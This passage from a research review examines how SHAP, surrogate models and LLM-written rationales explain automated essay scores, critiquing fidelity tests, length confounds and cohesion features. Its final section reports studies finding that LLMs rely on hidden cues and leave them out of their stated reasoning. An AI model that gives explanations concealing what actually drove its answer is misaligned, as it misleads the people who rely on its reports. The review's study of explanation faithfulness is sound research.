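The paper also describes a stricter criterion, under which the explanation's total has to come within 0.10 of the new score, and it doesn't make clear how the two fit together. These are the averages for GradientSHAP, using thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25:

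| Hidden layers | Precision, 0.10 | Recall, 0.10 | Precision, 0.25 | Recall, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.0% | 42.3% | 68.8% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 68.7% | 46.2% | 72.7% | 66.1% |
| 4 | 70.4% | 46.2% | 74.9% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 55.0% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| 6 | 73.4% | 52.2% | 78.8% | 74.8% |

A teacher can't safely conclude that vocabulary hardly affected a score just because one explanation from the six-layer scorer shows small values for all the vocabulary features. Recall was 52%, meaning that when leaving out a group of features changed the score by more than 0.10, the explanation indicated the change only about half the time. Precision was higher, as about 73% of the changes that explanations indicated did occur. Neither figure is the probability that a particular attribution is right, because the test used random groups of 70 features and never checked one feature alone. Results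 also varied widely, with standard deviations of 25 percentage points for recall and 38 for precision.

The higher threshold, 0.25, is more informative because a change of 0.10 often does not affect the rounded score. The explanations caught about three-quarters of the changes above 0.25.

Even exact SHAP values can differ from the effect of removing features, as they did for the invented scorer, so some of the misses may come from SHAP itself rather than from errors in estimating it. Setting 70 features to zero also gives the scorer a combination of values that no real story would have.

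The paper's title says that deep learning "really has pedagogical value", a claim based largely on the rise in fidelity from two layers to six. The evidence is weak. The five-layer network had the worst explanations, and the significance tests compared only the networks with two, four and six layers. The networks also differed in more than depth. The six-layer one had over twice as many weights as any other, and the five-layer one used a different training method. With one chosen ensemble per depth, the tests can show that these scorers differ, but not that depth is the reason.

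Kumar and Boulanger also compared SHAP with random explanations, which had a precision of 2% to 4% and a recall of about zero. But they counted a random explanation as wrong if any of its 32 features was among the 70 left out. A random choice would avoid all 70 less than once in 10,000 tries, so almost any method would have beaten this baseline. Random attributions of realistic sizes would have been a fairer comparison.

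They also argue that faithful explanations are evidence that a scorer has learned something, which is useful when the scorer is about as accurate as a constant guess. Faithful explanations don't show that the scorer has learned the rubric, since even a nearly useless scorer can have them. Faithfulness is still worth testing first, and Hemenway and Wolfe also compared fidelity before interpreting any SHAP values.

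### Hours or seconds

Students who want feedback between drafts need explanations quickly. KernelSHAP took about 8 hours to explain the two-layer scorer's results for the 314 test stories, or about a minute and a half per story, and 16 hours for the six-layer scorer. Using 50 representative points instead of the full set of reference stories cut the 8 hours to less than one. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP explained all the stories in a few seconds, although DeepSHAP wouldn't run on the six-layer scorer, apparently because of a software bug.

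The faster methods' explanations were almost as faithful as KernelSHAP's. On the two-layer scorer, with the 0.10 threshold, every version had a precision of about 64% and a recall of 41% to 43%. Limiting KernelSHAP's explanations to 16 features instead of 32 made no significant difference. For this kind of scorer, there seems to be no reason to use the slower KernelSHAP.

### Revising Essay 124

Kumar and Boulanger then tried using an explanation as feedback. The raters and the scorer both gave Essay 124 a score of 3. According to SHAP, its short length and its repetition of verbs from one sentence to the next lowered its score most.

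They first corrected some of the spelling and split the story's two long sentences into four. This version scored 3.47, and verb repetition was still the second most important feature. To forecast how much removing the repetition would help, they set this feature to eight values from 0 to 1, kept the other 281 features fixed, and scored each version. The forecast score with no repeated verbs was 3.65.

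Next they rewrote the verbs as a student might, describing patience as "exhibited" instead of "used" and changing "I use my patience" to "I demonstrate my patience". The scorer gave this version 3.98, a gain of 0.51 points, which was nearly three times the forecast gain of 0.18.

The forecast was too low because it accounted for a change in only one feature, and changing words can affect several. "Demonstrate" is longer and rarer than "use", so replacing one with the other can also change measures of word frequency, vocabulary variety and word association. Some of these features may also affect the score differently once the repetition is gone. Word count can't explain the gap, since it is the same in both versions. Kumar and Boulanger don't report how much each feature contributed to the extra 0.33 points, but they recommend TreeSHAP for future versions because it can measure how features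 interact.

The error didn't change the rounded score, because 3.65 and 3.98 both round to 4. It could as easily have changed it if the new verbs had lowered other features.

A higher score also doesn't prove that the story improved. No human rater scored the new version, and some of the edits are doubtful. For example, the second revision changes "can be rude" to "look rude", which means something different.

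### From finding faults to fixing them

Kumar and Boulanger argue for explanations mainly because they make a scorer correctable. An accuracy figure would have shown that the scorer misjudged Essay 228, but it wouldn't have identified the missed direct object or the rewarded fragments. Kumar and Boulanger suggest repairs such as training on nonsense essays, checking that a text meets a minimum quality before scoring it, and letting teachers specify whether a feature should raise or lower the score. They also want teachers to be able to flag wrong scores and "fire" a scorer that does badly, and students to be able to appeal to a human.

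The first half of this argument is convincing because the faults are specific enough for a developer to investigate. The second half is untested, since the researchers never retrained the scorer with any of these repairs. The paper therefore doesn't show that a developer could fix one fault without making the rest of the scorer worse.

Kumar and Boulanger's companion paper, *Automated Essay Scoring and the Deep Learning Black Box* (2020), offers some indirect evidence. They scored the same stories after removing every feature that directly counted words. Their best networks still reached 55.4% exact matches and a QWK of 0.69 on Style, so removing word count seems to have reduced accuracy little, if at all.

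But length could still affect the score. One of the strongest remaining features was the number of distinct function words divided by the square root of their total number, a ratio that depends on length. When Kumar and Boulanger shuffled its values among the test stories, exact matches fell by about 2.5 percentage points. HD-D for function words, with its 42-word boundary, was nearly as important. A developer who deletes a suspicious feature therefore needs a fresh explanation of the new scorer, because other features may now have the same effect.

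It's also unclear how far these faults apply to other scorers. All the stories answer one prompt, and most are so short that a boundary at 42 words matters more than it would for a 600-word essay. *SHAPed automated essay scoring* (Boulanger and Kumar, 2020) applied SHAP to the organization trait as well, so the method isn't limited to Style.

No teachers or students took part in the study. Kumar and Boulanger left for later work both studying how the feedback affects students' writing and translating feature names into language that teachers and students would understand. Their explanations also don't show where in a story a problem occurs. The writer of Essay 124 could learn that repeated verbs had lowered the score, but would have to find those verbs alone.

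## What scoring models reward in cohesion and vocabulary

Kumar and Boulanger's Style scorer relied heavily on length and misjudged the vocabulary of very short stories. It is unclear whether other scorers behave the same way, because only a few researchers have applied SHAP to feature-based essay scorers, and several of them used the same Grade 7 stories. Research on human raters gives some indication, since a scorer trained on human scores will tend to reward whatever correlates with high scores.

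### Three scorers compared

*Incorporating Fine-Grained Linguistic Features and Explainable AI into Multi-Dimensional Automated Writing Assessment* (2024) applies SHAP to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. *A Dual-Model Framework for Writing Assessment* (Tang, Engelhard and colleagues, 2025) uses essays from a much wider range of grades to train two models, a weighted sum fitted with LASSO and a set of boosted trees fitted with XGBoost. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in human scores, or in measured proficiency, that a model explains.

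| Study | Essays | Models | Accuracy | Leading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Boulanger | 1,567 Grade 7 stories about patience | Neural networks | Best QWK 0.67–0.70 (Style) | Word count |
| *Incorporating Fine-Grained Linguistic Features and Explainable AI into Multi-Dimensional Automated Writing Assessment* | The same set of stories | Random forest, the best of six types tried | R² 0.73–0.78 for each trait; QWK 0.86 for the total score | HD-D for content words, number of sentences, word count |
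| Tang and colleagues | 5,638 informational essays, Grades 6–12 | LASSO and XGBoost | R² mostly 0.2–0.4; no power to predict new cases in Grades 9–12 | Length, syntactic density, global semantic organization |

The random forest's accuracy on Style looks too good. The lowest correlation between the two human raters on any trait was 0.545, and that trait is probably Style, where their QWK was 0.54. When two raters' scores correlate at $r$, the reliable share of the variation in their combined score is about

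$$\frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{2 \times 0.545}{1.545} = 0.71.$$

The rest is noise that no feature should be able to predict, yet the model's R² for Style is 0.74. A gap that small could arise by chance in a test set of a few hundred stories, or from a leak, for example if the scores of the test stories influenced the choice of features. Either way, the accuracy figures only weakly support the feature rankings.

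The rankings also differ little from trait to trait. HD-D for content words came first for Style and for the total score, and word count came first for Ideas. Both raised scores for Organization as well, while frequent use of common words lowered them. Human raters tend to give a story similar scores on all four traits, so those scores give a model little basis for learning to distinguish the traits. A teacher who sees "vocabulary" at the top of an explanation for Organization may be looking at a sign of general writing skill.

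Boulanger and Kumar studied the organization trait, which covers whether ideas and events connect clearly and follow a logical order. They used SHAP to look for the best range of values for each feature, and treated the links they found between features and organization as hypotheses about causes.

The results from Tang and colleagues are more modest. In published comments on their draft, one reviewer put R² at about 0.2–0.3 for LASSO and 0.3–0.4 for XGBoost. Another reviewer noted that the models seemed to predict students' overall ability on the test instead of their essay scores, which would partly explain the gap between their results and the random forest's. For Grades 9–12, SHAP can still rank the features of a model that fails on new essays, but the ranking would reflect chance patterns in the training data. Tang and colleagues conclude that scoring high-school writing requires features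 that describe the discourse as a whole.

### Connectives and pronouns

Connectives have only a small role in these scorers. In the random forest, the number of positive logical connectives (words such as "consequently") was one of the ten strongest features for Style, but not for Ideas or the total score. Connectives also had a minor role in Organization in a neural scorer of the same stories, which was trained without direct word counts. Shuffling its measures of connective variety, negative connectives and adjective variety lowered its accuracy by a total of 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points, which is little for a trait about how ideas connect.

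Human raters often prefer essays with fewer connectives. *Say more and be more coherent* (Crossley and McNamara, 2016) reviews evidence that young writers depend on explicit links such as connectives and pronouns, and start to use fewer of them around eighth grade. Among older students, essays with more of these links are usually weaker. Seventh-graders are close to the turning point, so a model that scores their stories might reward connectives while one that scores college essays penalizes them. Both models could be reproducing their raters' preferences correctly.

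The type of connective also matters. According to the research review in the random forest paper, strong essays by native speakers contain fewer positive connectives but more expressions of contrast. Because these tendencies are opposite, a feature that counts all connectives together may show almost no effect.

There is less evidence on pronouns, and some of it has nothing to do with cohesion. In the neural scorer trained without word counts, the share of second-person pronouns was the most important feature for Ideas, and shuffling it lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. The prompt probably explains this, because a student who writes "you should always wait your turn" is giving general advice instead of telling a story. On a prompt that asks for advice, the same feature might have no effect or the opposite effect.

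Pronouns that refer back to earlier nouns are closer to what teachers mean by cohesion. In one study of college essays that Crossley and McNamara review, essays that scored higher on measures of such references tended to be rated less coherent. Weaker writers may use more of these pronouns, so the result doesn't show that the pronouns confused readers.

### Links between sentences and across the text

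Crossley and McNamara's earlier work shows why a single "cohesion" score can mislead. Expert raters judged college essays on several qualities, and their coherence ratings predicted overall quality better than their ratings of thesis, argument or grammar did. But most measures of links between neighboring sentences did not correlate with rated coherence, and the rest correlated negatively. Measures of links across the whole text, such as similarity in meaning between the first and last paragraphs, correlated positively.

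The correlations were modest, around 0.3 for the global measures. A test of TAACO on 313 timed essays by first-year college students produced broadly similar results. In *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy (2010) found that none of 26 cohesion measures separated highly rated essays from poorly rated ones. The highly rated essays instead had features of difficult text.

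One reason is that trained raters can connect neighboring sentences without help. Another is that overlap also measures repetition. A student with a small vocabulary will repeat words from one sentence to the next, which raises local overlap. Global overlap rises when a student returns to the opening idea at the end, which is more likely if the student planned the essay.

The scorers only partly fit this pattern. Global semantic organization strongly predicted scores on Tang and colleagues' middle-school essays, as the research on raters would suggest. But the random forest's ten strongest features for Style included similarity between adjacent sentences, which is a local measure. Stories of about 170 words often have only one or two paragraphs, so there may have been little global organization to measure.

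The relationship between sentence overlap and essay ratings can depend on the task. Among second-language writers, more overlap between sentences was associated with lower ratings when they wrote from their own knowledge, but with higher ratings when they had to draw on texts they had read or heard. This is probably because good answers to source-based tasks reuse the sources' key terms. A scorer trained on one type of task could therefore give misleading scores on the other.

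Researchers also divide cohesion differently, so two studies that both report an effect of "cohesion" may have measured different things. *Enhancing Essay Cohesion Assessment* (2025), for example, uses 325 features for essays in Portuguese, including 21 for semantic cohesion, 9 for referential cohesion, 7 for sequential cohesion and 87 measures from the Portuguese version of Coh-Metrix.

### Lexical diversity

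Varied vocabulary usually goes with higher scores. In the French certification essays in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, measures of word diversity correlated with proficiency at 0.64, second only to errors at −0.79. *Computationally derived linguistic features of L2 narrative essays* reports that lexical diversity and sophistication (the use of less common words) best predicted ratings for 104 stories by Iranian learners of English.

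*Linguistic Predictors of L2 Writing Performance Variations* (2025) compared several types of task and found that lexical diversity was generally less important than lexical sophistication. The two measures overlap, because a writer who knows rare words also has more words to choose from. Their order of importance can therefore depend on which versions of each measure a researcher includes.

Diversity was a top predictor in Tang and colleagues' XGBoost model, but their LASSO model did not use it. They suggest that diversity matters only in combination with other features, which a weighted sum can't represent. At least two other explanations are possible. The effect may be curved, with more variety helping up to a point and then making no difference. LASSO also tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others, so it may have kept length and dropped diversity. SHAP interaction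 values and a dependence plot could help distinguish these explanations.

The random forest's leading feature is a version of HD-D in which all 42 words in the sample must be content words. Content words make up roughly half of ordinary English text, so a story may need 80 or 90 words to reach 42 of them. If this version also returns zero for texts that are too short, the length cutoff would affect many more of these stories than it did in Kumar and Boulanger's scorer.

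The reported SHAP values are consistent with this. Most of the values for HD-D were positive, and since a feature's SHAP values average roughly zero over the reference essays, a minority must have been strongly negative. A group of short stories with an HD-D of zero would produce that pattern. Rerunning SHAP without those stories would show how much of the effect comes from varied vocabulary.

### Separating length from everything else

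Length complicates all of these comparisons because most counts rise with it. *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025) lists features that earlier work selected because they correlated at 0.6 or higher with essay scores. They include the numbers of words, sentences, characters, nouns and long words, all of which rise with length. A raw count of connectives could correlate with scores for the same reason.

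A partial correlation estimates how a feature $x$ relates to the score $y$ among essays of similar length $z$:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose that in a set of essays, length correlates at 0.60 with scores, and the type-token ratio correlates at −0.70 with length and −0.30 with scores. Controlling for length, the partial correlation between the type-token ratio and scores is +0.21. Among essays of the same length, then, those with more varied vocabulary tend to score higher, even though the raw correlation makes varied vocabulary look like a disadvantage.

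Adjusting for length can also turn a positive correlation negative. If the number of connectives correlates at 0.90 with length and 0.50 with scores, its partial correlation with scores is −0.11. A researcher using the raw count would report that raters like connectives, but after adjusting for length would report a slight dislike.

SHAP doesn't adjust for essay length, and removing word count from the scorer probably isn't enough, because other features Kumar and Boulanger used also depend on length. Using densities instead of counts and comparing attributions among essays of similar length would be more informative. A reviewer of Tang and colleagues' draft also suggested testing how sensitive the results were to length, because longer essays naturally have more complex structures.

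Controlling for length can also remove too much, because some of length's effect on scores is legitimate. In an experiment by Crossley and McNamara, 35 first-year college students each wrote two persuasive essays in 25 minutes apiece, then had 15 more minutes per essay to add at least two paragraphs of examples. The added content raised expert raters' scores for overall quality. Since the same students wrote both versions, differences in skill between writers of long and short essays can't explain the gain.

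*Fleshing out your text* examined descriptive and argumentative texts by Dutch adolescents and found that the depth of elaboration affected quality more than its breadth. Word count doesn't measure this difference, because one well-developed example can be as long as three undeveloped ones.

The value of length also depends on the task and the trait. In *Linguistic Predictors of L2 Writing Performance Variations*, fluency, usually measured by the amount written, was highly important for narrative and expository tasks, while sophisticated vocabulary mattered as much or more on argumentative tasks. *Neural Networks or Linguistic Features?* reports that adding length features to a neural scorer of argumentative essays helped most with organization traits, apparently because they carry information about an essay's structure. Length may therefore be a reasonable clue to organization in ordinary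 essays, although students can easily inflate it.

### From attribution to writing advice

A student who reads that connectives raised a score may decide to use more of them. That decision depends on four assumptions:

1. The attribution describes the scorer correctly.
2. Increasing the feature in this essay would raise the score.
3. What raises the score also improves the essay.
4. The student can increase the feature without making something else worse.

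Explanations are often partly inaccurate, and even Kumar and Boulanger's best ones missed about half of the score changes above 0.10. An attribution also doesn't show how an edit would change the score. An essay might have gained points for having 3 connectives per 100 words when the reference essays had 1, but raising that to 6 could lower its score if the effect peaks at 3.

A scoring model learns from essays by different writers, so it can't distinguish features that make an essay better from features that are merely common among better writers. Suppose strong writers order their ideas so clearly that they need few connectives. The model would learn to associate connectives with low scores, and SHAP would correctly show that they lowered a weak student's score. If the student then deleted every "because", the score might rise even though the essay became harder to follow.

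The other half of Crossley and McNamara's experiment shows that this worry is realistic. An expert in discourse revised the students' essays, both with and without the extra paragraphs, to strengthen the links within them, bringing the total to 280 texts. Raters scored the more cohesive versions higher for both quality and coherence, although earlier studies had found no correlation, or a negative one, between local cohesion and quality in finished essays. Comparing essays by different writers thus led to a different conclusion about cohesion than revising the same essay, which is what a student who receives advice would do.

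The expert strengthened local and global links together, so the experiment doesn't show which kind helped. It also doesn't show that students could do the same. The expert worked out what each passage meant before linking it to the next, whereas a student who wants a higher connective count can skip that step.

Padding is the extreme case. Suppose a 600-word essay has 12 connectives, or 2.0 per 100 words. If the student puts "furthermore" in front of 20 sentences, the density rises to 5.2 and the essay gets 20 words longer, but its argument doesn't change. The scorer's training data probably included no essays like this, so it may score the essay as if it were long and its ideas well connected. Les Perelman, a critic of machine scoring, has shown that enough meaningless text can mislead scorers. Features become worse evidence of good writing once students know they affect the score.

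A defender of attributions can reply that they still help direct a teacher's attention. This weaker claim doesn't require the third or fourth assumption. If an explanation attributes a lower score to low overlap between paragraphs, the teacher can check whether the conclusion really has little connection to the introduction. If it attributes the lower score to too many connectives, the teacher can check whether each "however" introduces a contrast. The teacher then gives advice based on the essay. Boulanger and Kumar treat their results as causal hypotheses, which fits this use well.

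Even so, an attribution may point to something that isn't a problem. Crossley and McNamara cite evidence that successful essays come in several distinct styles, including an academic style with long, complex text and an accessible style with more cohesion. An essay in the academic style could lose points for low cohesion without having any fault. Checking such leads also takes time, so the reply is convincing only if teachers find more real problems with attributions than they would in the same time without them.

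### Second-language writers

Cohesion features could put second-language writers at a disadvantage. Many learners are taught to mark every step of an argument with a connective. A scorer trained mainly on native speakers' essays might have learned to associate heavy use of connectives with low scores, and so take points away even when the learner uses each one correctly.

The research on raters doesn't settle how likely this is. The random forest paper describes the findings for second-language writing as mixed, and cites studies in which connectives and overlap correlated negatively with quality. But university students in an English course wrote essays with more local and global cohesion at the end of a semester than at the start. More cohesion can therefore be a sign of progress for learners, and a scorer that penalized it could lower their scores for improving.

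A count of connectives also doesn't show whether the writer uses them correctly. *Integrating metadiscourse analysis with transformer based models* measures both the use and the accuracy of metadiscourse markers, which are expressions that guide a reader through a text. Even the less proficient learners used them accurately and chose ones that suited the genre. A frequency feature would give these learners no credit for that skill and would reward other writers for misplaced markers.

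In the French certification study, the correlations between 48 linguistic features and proficiency hardly changed when the researchers replaced the reference levels with those assigned by a single human rater or a model. The average change was about +0.01 for humans and −0.01 for models. This suggests that, overall, the models rewarded these features about as much as the raters did, although the differences could be larger for a few features.

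*Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* found a clearer difference in the scoring of 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. The total scores were highly consistent, but the language model gave more weight to grammar, sophisticated vocabulary and complex sentences. Human raters were more forgiving of small errors and gave more weight to content and visual presentation. A learner with good ideas but imperfect grammar might therefore get a higher score from a human, though rewarding neat presentation isn't necessarily fairer.

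Research on other languages doesn't always include cohesion. In *The influence of linguistic features on L2 Chinese writing quality*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured vocabulary and syntax, but not cohesion, in 340 texts by 115 secondary-school students in Hong Kong with different first languages. To test directly whether a scoring model penalizes learners, researchers could match learners' essays with native speakers' essays that received the same human scores, then compare the machine's scores. If the learners' essays scored lower, researchers could use SHAP to check whether the cohesion features were responsible.

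## Explaining scores from transformers and large language models

That check works only on a scorer that has cohesion features. A transformer has only the numbers it computes for each token in the essay, 768 per token in a common mid-sized model. SHAP could divide the score among those 768 numbers, but a teacher can't use the information that number 412 added 0.1 points.

The internal activity of LLMs does hold information about writing quality. Huang and colleagues trained a simple regression to predict human scores from this activity in each of their 25 LLMs. On the 30 full essays in their set, the regression explained 77% of the variation in human scores on average, using each model's best layer. Across all three writing tasks, though, accuracy was typically about a third lower at the last layer than at the best one, and in 14 of 75 cases the last layer gave worse predictions than a constant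 guess. So a researcher may find information inside a model that the model doesn't use when it produces a score.

Researchers have therefore looked for explanations outside the network. They train an interpretable model to imitate the scorer, attribute the score to words or sentences, or ask an LLM to justify its score in writing.

### Imitating the scorer with readable features

LIME fits a surrogate around one essay, while a global surrogate imitates the scorer over all essays. Hemenway and Wolfe built several global surrogates for each of six scorers. They used three writing prompts from Grades 6 and 8, with about 12,700 responses per prompt and human scores for two traits, Expression and Conventions. They fine-tuned a separate copy of DeBERTa, a transformer, for each combination of prompt and trait. The scorers agreed well with human raters (QWK from about 0.78 to 0.89).

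Hemenway and Wolfe then set the human scores aside and tried to predict DeBERTa's scores from their 61 readable features. They compared four kinds of surrogate:

| Surrogate | How it uses the 61 features | Variation in DeBERTa's scores reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven groups | Averages them in six groups chosen in advance, then fits a weighted sum | 33–57% |
| Hierarchical clusters | Averages them in 3 to 10 clusters of correlated features, then fits a weighted sum | 26–55% |
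| Factor analysis | Estimates up to eight underlying factors, then fits a weighted sum | 43–86% |
| Random forest | Feeds all the features separately into 100 decision trees | 81–95% |

The forest did best for all six scorers, and its lead is probably larger than the table suggests. Hemenway and Wolfe tested it on responses it had not been fitted to, but tested the other three on the responses used to fit them, which tends to inflate results. They couldn't tell whether the forest did better because it can represent curves and interactions or because averaging the features loses information. Giving a forest the six group averages instead of the 61 features would help answer that.

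A teacher would find the six-group version easiest to read, but in the worst case it reproduced only a third of the variation in DeBERTa's scores, so the teacher could have learned little about DeBERTa from its weights. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore insist on measuring fidelity before interpreting any feature, and they used only the forests from then on.

Even a forest's prediction can be far from DeBERTa's score for a single student. With an R² of 0.81, the forest's typical error is about 0.44 times the standard deviation of DeBERTa's scores ($\sqrt{1-0.81} \approx 0.44$). If that standard deviation is 0.8 points, the error is about 0.35 points, enough to change many rounded scores. With an R² of 0.95, the error is about 0.18 points. The forests are therefore better evidence about how a scorer treats thousands of responses than about why one student got a 3. Hemenway and Wolfe suggest adding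 explanations of individual responses, partly to find the ones where the forest and the transformer disagree.

The fidelity figures also come from ordinary student writing. The forest uses only the 61 features, while DeBERTa processes the words themselves, so their scores might differ considerably for an essay padded with "furthermore" or copied out twice.

### The cohesion measure that led every ranking

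Hemenway and Wolfe explained each forest with interventional TreeSHAP, using up to 500 reference responses, and ranked the features by the average size of their SHAP values. "Cohesion strength" came first for all six scorers. This measure includes the number of sentences as well as the links between them, so its rank doesn't necessarily mean that the links matter so much.

Other leading features also depend on length. "Response completeness", which ranked high throughout, is just a sentence count capped at five. "Cohesion efficiency" combines cohesion with length or development. Plain overlap between neighboring sentences stood out for both traits on only one of the three prompts. This suggests that much of the importance attributed to "cohesion" comes from the number of sentences. Hemenway and Wolfe didn't separate the two, but refitting the forests without the combined measures would be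 a simple way to do so.

The Expression and Conventions scorers relied on mostly the same features, sharing 15 to 18 of their top 20 on each prompt. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from 61 features would share only six or seven. Hemenway and Wolfe don't consider the overlap a fault in itself, since a student who develops ideas well often controls sentences well too.

The traits differed more in emphasis. Vocabulary measures such as "lexical precision" and "expressive range" mattered relatively more for Expression, and clause length, readability and sentence control for Conventions. The comparison used raw SHAP values, which are larger for a scorer whose scores are more spread out, so a feature could look more important for Expression because Expression scores varied more. Dividing each feature's importance by the total for its scorer would remove that problem.

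### Why grammar hardly counted toward Conventions

Next, Hemenway and Wolfe compared the rankings with the scoring rubrics. One researcher listed in advance which features belonged to each part of each rubric, and the correspondence was

$$A = \frac{\text{importance of the top 15 features that are on the rubric's list}}{\text{importance of all top 15 features}}.$$

It came to 90% to 95% for Expression but only 12% to 18% for Conventions.

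The lists of matching features could by themselves produce much of the gap between the low figure for Conventions and the high figure for Expression. Cohesion strength counts as a match for Expression, whose rubric covers organization, but not for Conventions. Suppose two scorers behave identically, each with 60% of its feature importance on cohesion, 30% on vocabulary and 10% on sentence control. The correspondence would be 90% for a scorer labelled Expression and 10% for one labelled Conventions. The high figure for Expression should also be read with caution, because some of the importance credited to cohesion probably reflects essay length.

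Hemenway and Wolfe give three possible reasons for the low figure, but their data can't distinguish between them. Their grammar and mechanics features may be too crude. The punctuation measure checks for patterns such as a missing space after a mark, the grammar measure covers only some subject-verb agreement errors, and they describe no spelling check. The researcher's list may also have left out features that do reflect conventions. Or DeBERTa may actually base its Conventions scores on the general quality of the response.

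Each possibility calls for a different test. Hemenway and Wolfe recommend adding direct measures of spelling, punctuation and grammar. If these rise to the top of the rankings, the old features were at fault. Having several people draw up the lists independently would show how much depends on one researcher's judgment. The best test of DeBERTa itself, which needs no surrogate, is to correct every spelling and grammar error in a response, change nothing else, and score it again. If the Conventions score barely moves, the scorer isn't responding to conventions.

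The forests reproduced at least 81% of the variation without good grammar measures, so at most 19% could depend on errors unrelated to the 61 features. This is slight evidence against blaming the features. But errors are often related to those features. If students who make many mistakes also write short, poorly connected responses, DeBERTa's scores could depend on the mistakes even though the forest predicts the same scores from the number of sentences.

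### Crediting words and sentences

A surrogate's features don't show where in the essay a problem occurs. Attributions to words or sentences do, but they don't show what the problem is. If a sentence has a SHAP value of −0.3 points, the teacher still has to work out whether the spelling, the vocabulary or the idea lowered the score.

Knowing only which parts of an essay affected the score can expose some faults. If a scorer cuts its input at 512 tokens, for example, every sentence after the cut would get an attribution of exactly zero. A teacher who saw that a whole conclusion had no effect on the score would have good reason to ask why.

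Some uses of SHAP on transformers attribute a score to features such as grammar rather than to words in the text. *基于E5-SHAP算法的可解释英语作文自动评分语言模型* (王, 单 and colleagues, 2025) describes a scorer for English compositions called E5-SHAP. It converts the text to numbers with a transformer called E5, averages them, and computes a score with a regression layer. The system evaluates six dimensions, including grammar, syntax and vocabulary diversity, and uses SHAP to calculate how much each feature affected the final score. It reached a QWK of 0.84, and 王 and colleagues call it more accurate and interpretable than existing models. The QWK supports only the claim about accuracy. Interpretability needs separate evidence, such as a deletion test. Knowing that grammar lowered the total also doesn't explain how the transformer judged the grammar.

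Another approach is to score individual sentences. In *Through the Sentence Lens*, Mora Melanchthon, Keller and Horbach start from the human score for a whole essay and remove parts of the input (ablation) to derive approximate scores for its sentences. They then train models on these scores. On two collections of student essays, ASAP and MEWS, they found a trade-off between accuracy on whole essays and detail about sentences. For language quality, most of the sentence models did about as well as a model that used the whole essay. For content, the results were better on prompts with shorter texts.

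That difference makes sense because a reader can spot a grammar error or a well-chosen word within one sentence, but has to know the thesis to judge whether an example supports it. In longer essays, more of the content depends on such connections, which a score for a single sentence cannot capture.

### Do the credited sentences move the score?

Bueno and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between SHAP and an LLM's own choice of evidence, though on classroom transcripts instead of essays. Eight fine-tuned transformers and nine LLMs scored the teacher's feedback in 1,230 segments of mathematics lessons. For the transformers, SHAP treated each sentence as a feature. The LLMs had to list the numbers of the ten sentences that mattered most.

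Bueno and colleagues then deleted the chosen sentences one at a time and scored the transcript again after each deletion. These are the average changes per deletion, on a scale of 1 to 7:

| Scorers | Who chose the sentences | Smallest average change | Largest average change | Mean over the scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fine-tuned transformers | SHAP | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Nine LLMs | The same LLM | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.017 |

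Bueno and colleagues also tested six of the models with random deletions of similar length. Deleting the chosen sentences moved the score more than random deletions for every model except DeBERTa large, so both kinds of explanation found some text that mattered. The averages are almost equal, which hardly supports the paper's conclusion that SHAP is substantially more faithful. The largest change came from deleting sentences that an LLM, Qwen3 235B, had itself listed. The two rows also describe different scorers, so a larger change may mean only that a scorer is more sensitive. DeBERTa large, the most accurate of the transformers, gave nearly every transcript about the same score, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so deletions could change little.

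Bueno and colleagues' case for SHAP depends more on swapping the lists of sentences that SHAP and the LLMs selected. When they deleted the LLMs' selections and rescored the transcripts with fine-tuned transformers, the scores moved much less than when they deleted SHAP's. This isn't surprising, because SHAP's selections were based on those transformers and the LLMs' were not. The reverse swap is stronger evidence, because deleting only the sentence that SHAP ranked highest for a transformer was often enough to change an LLM's score, even though SHAP had never been applied to the LLM.

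On average, SHAP and the LLMs had only one or two of their ten chosen sentences in common. Some LLMs returned too few sentences or sentence numbers that didn't exist, even after ten attempts. Every scorer in the experiment was about as inaccurate as a constant guess or worse, so the results are better evidence about how to test explanations than about which explanation method a school should use for essays.

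### Written rationales

An LLM can write a rationale for every essay at little cost, such as "The essay takes a clear position but supports it with only one example." This is far easier to read than a list of attributions. It uses the language of the rubric, gives a reason, and suggests what to do next.

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compared LLM rationales with those of an experienced rater. Thirty American college students each wrote an email in Chinese for a practice version of an advanced-placement task, and seven LLMs scored the emails from 0 to 6 after seeing a few scored examples. GPT-4o agreed best with the experienced rater, reaching a QWK of 0.86, close to the 0.87 between that rater and a second one, while Gemini 1.5 reached only 0.44.

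To compare the rationales, the researchers converted each one to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the angle between the lists, so that 1 means identical. Their summary says that rationales were more alike when the LLM and the rater gave the same score. Their own averages show the opposite for six of the seven LLMs:

| LLM | Same score | One point apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
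| GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

Most of these differences are small, and the last figure for Gemini 2.0 rests on a single email. Still, they don't support the idea that a human-like rationale indicates a matching score. GPT-4o had the best scores and unremarkable rationales, while o1 had some of the most human-like rationales and a QWK of only 0.66. The measure was also rough, because Hua and colleagues removed all non-English characters before the comparison, including any Chinese words that a rationale quoted from the student's email.

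A better measure of how closely the rationales resemble human ones would not show whether they are faithful, because resemblance shows only that a rationale is plausible. An LLM could learn from its training text what graders usually write about a weak email and write the same thing, regardless of what determined the score.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that this happens. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that LLMs often relied on hidden cues to reach an answer and left those cues out of their reasoning. A later team found that newer reasoning models also had low reveal rates, where

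$$\text{reveal rate} = \frac{\text{cases where a cue changed the answer and the explanation mentions it}}{\text{all cases where the cue changed the answer}}.$$

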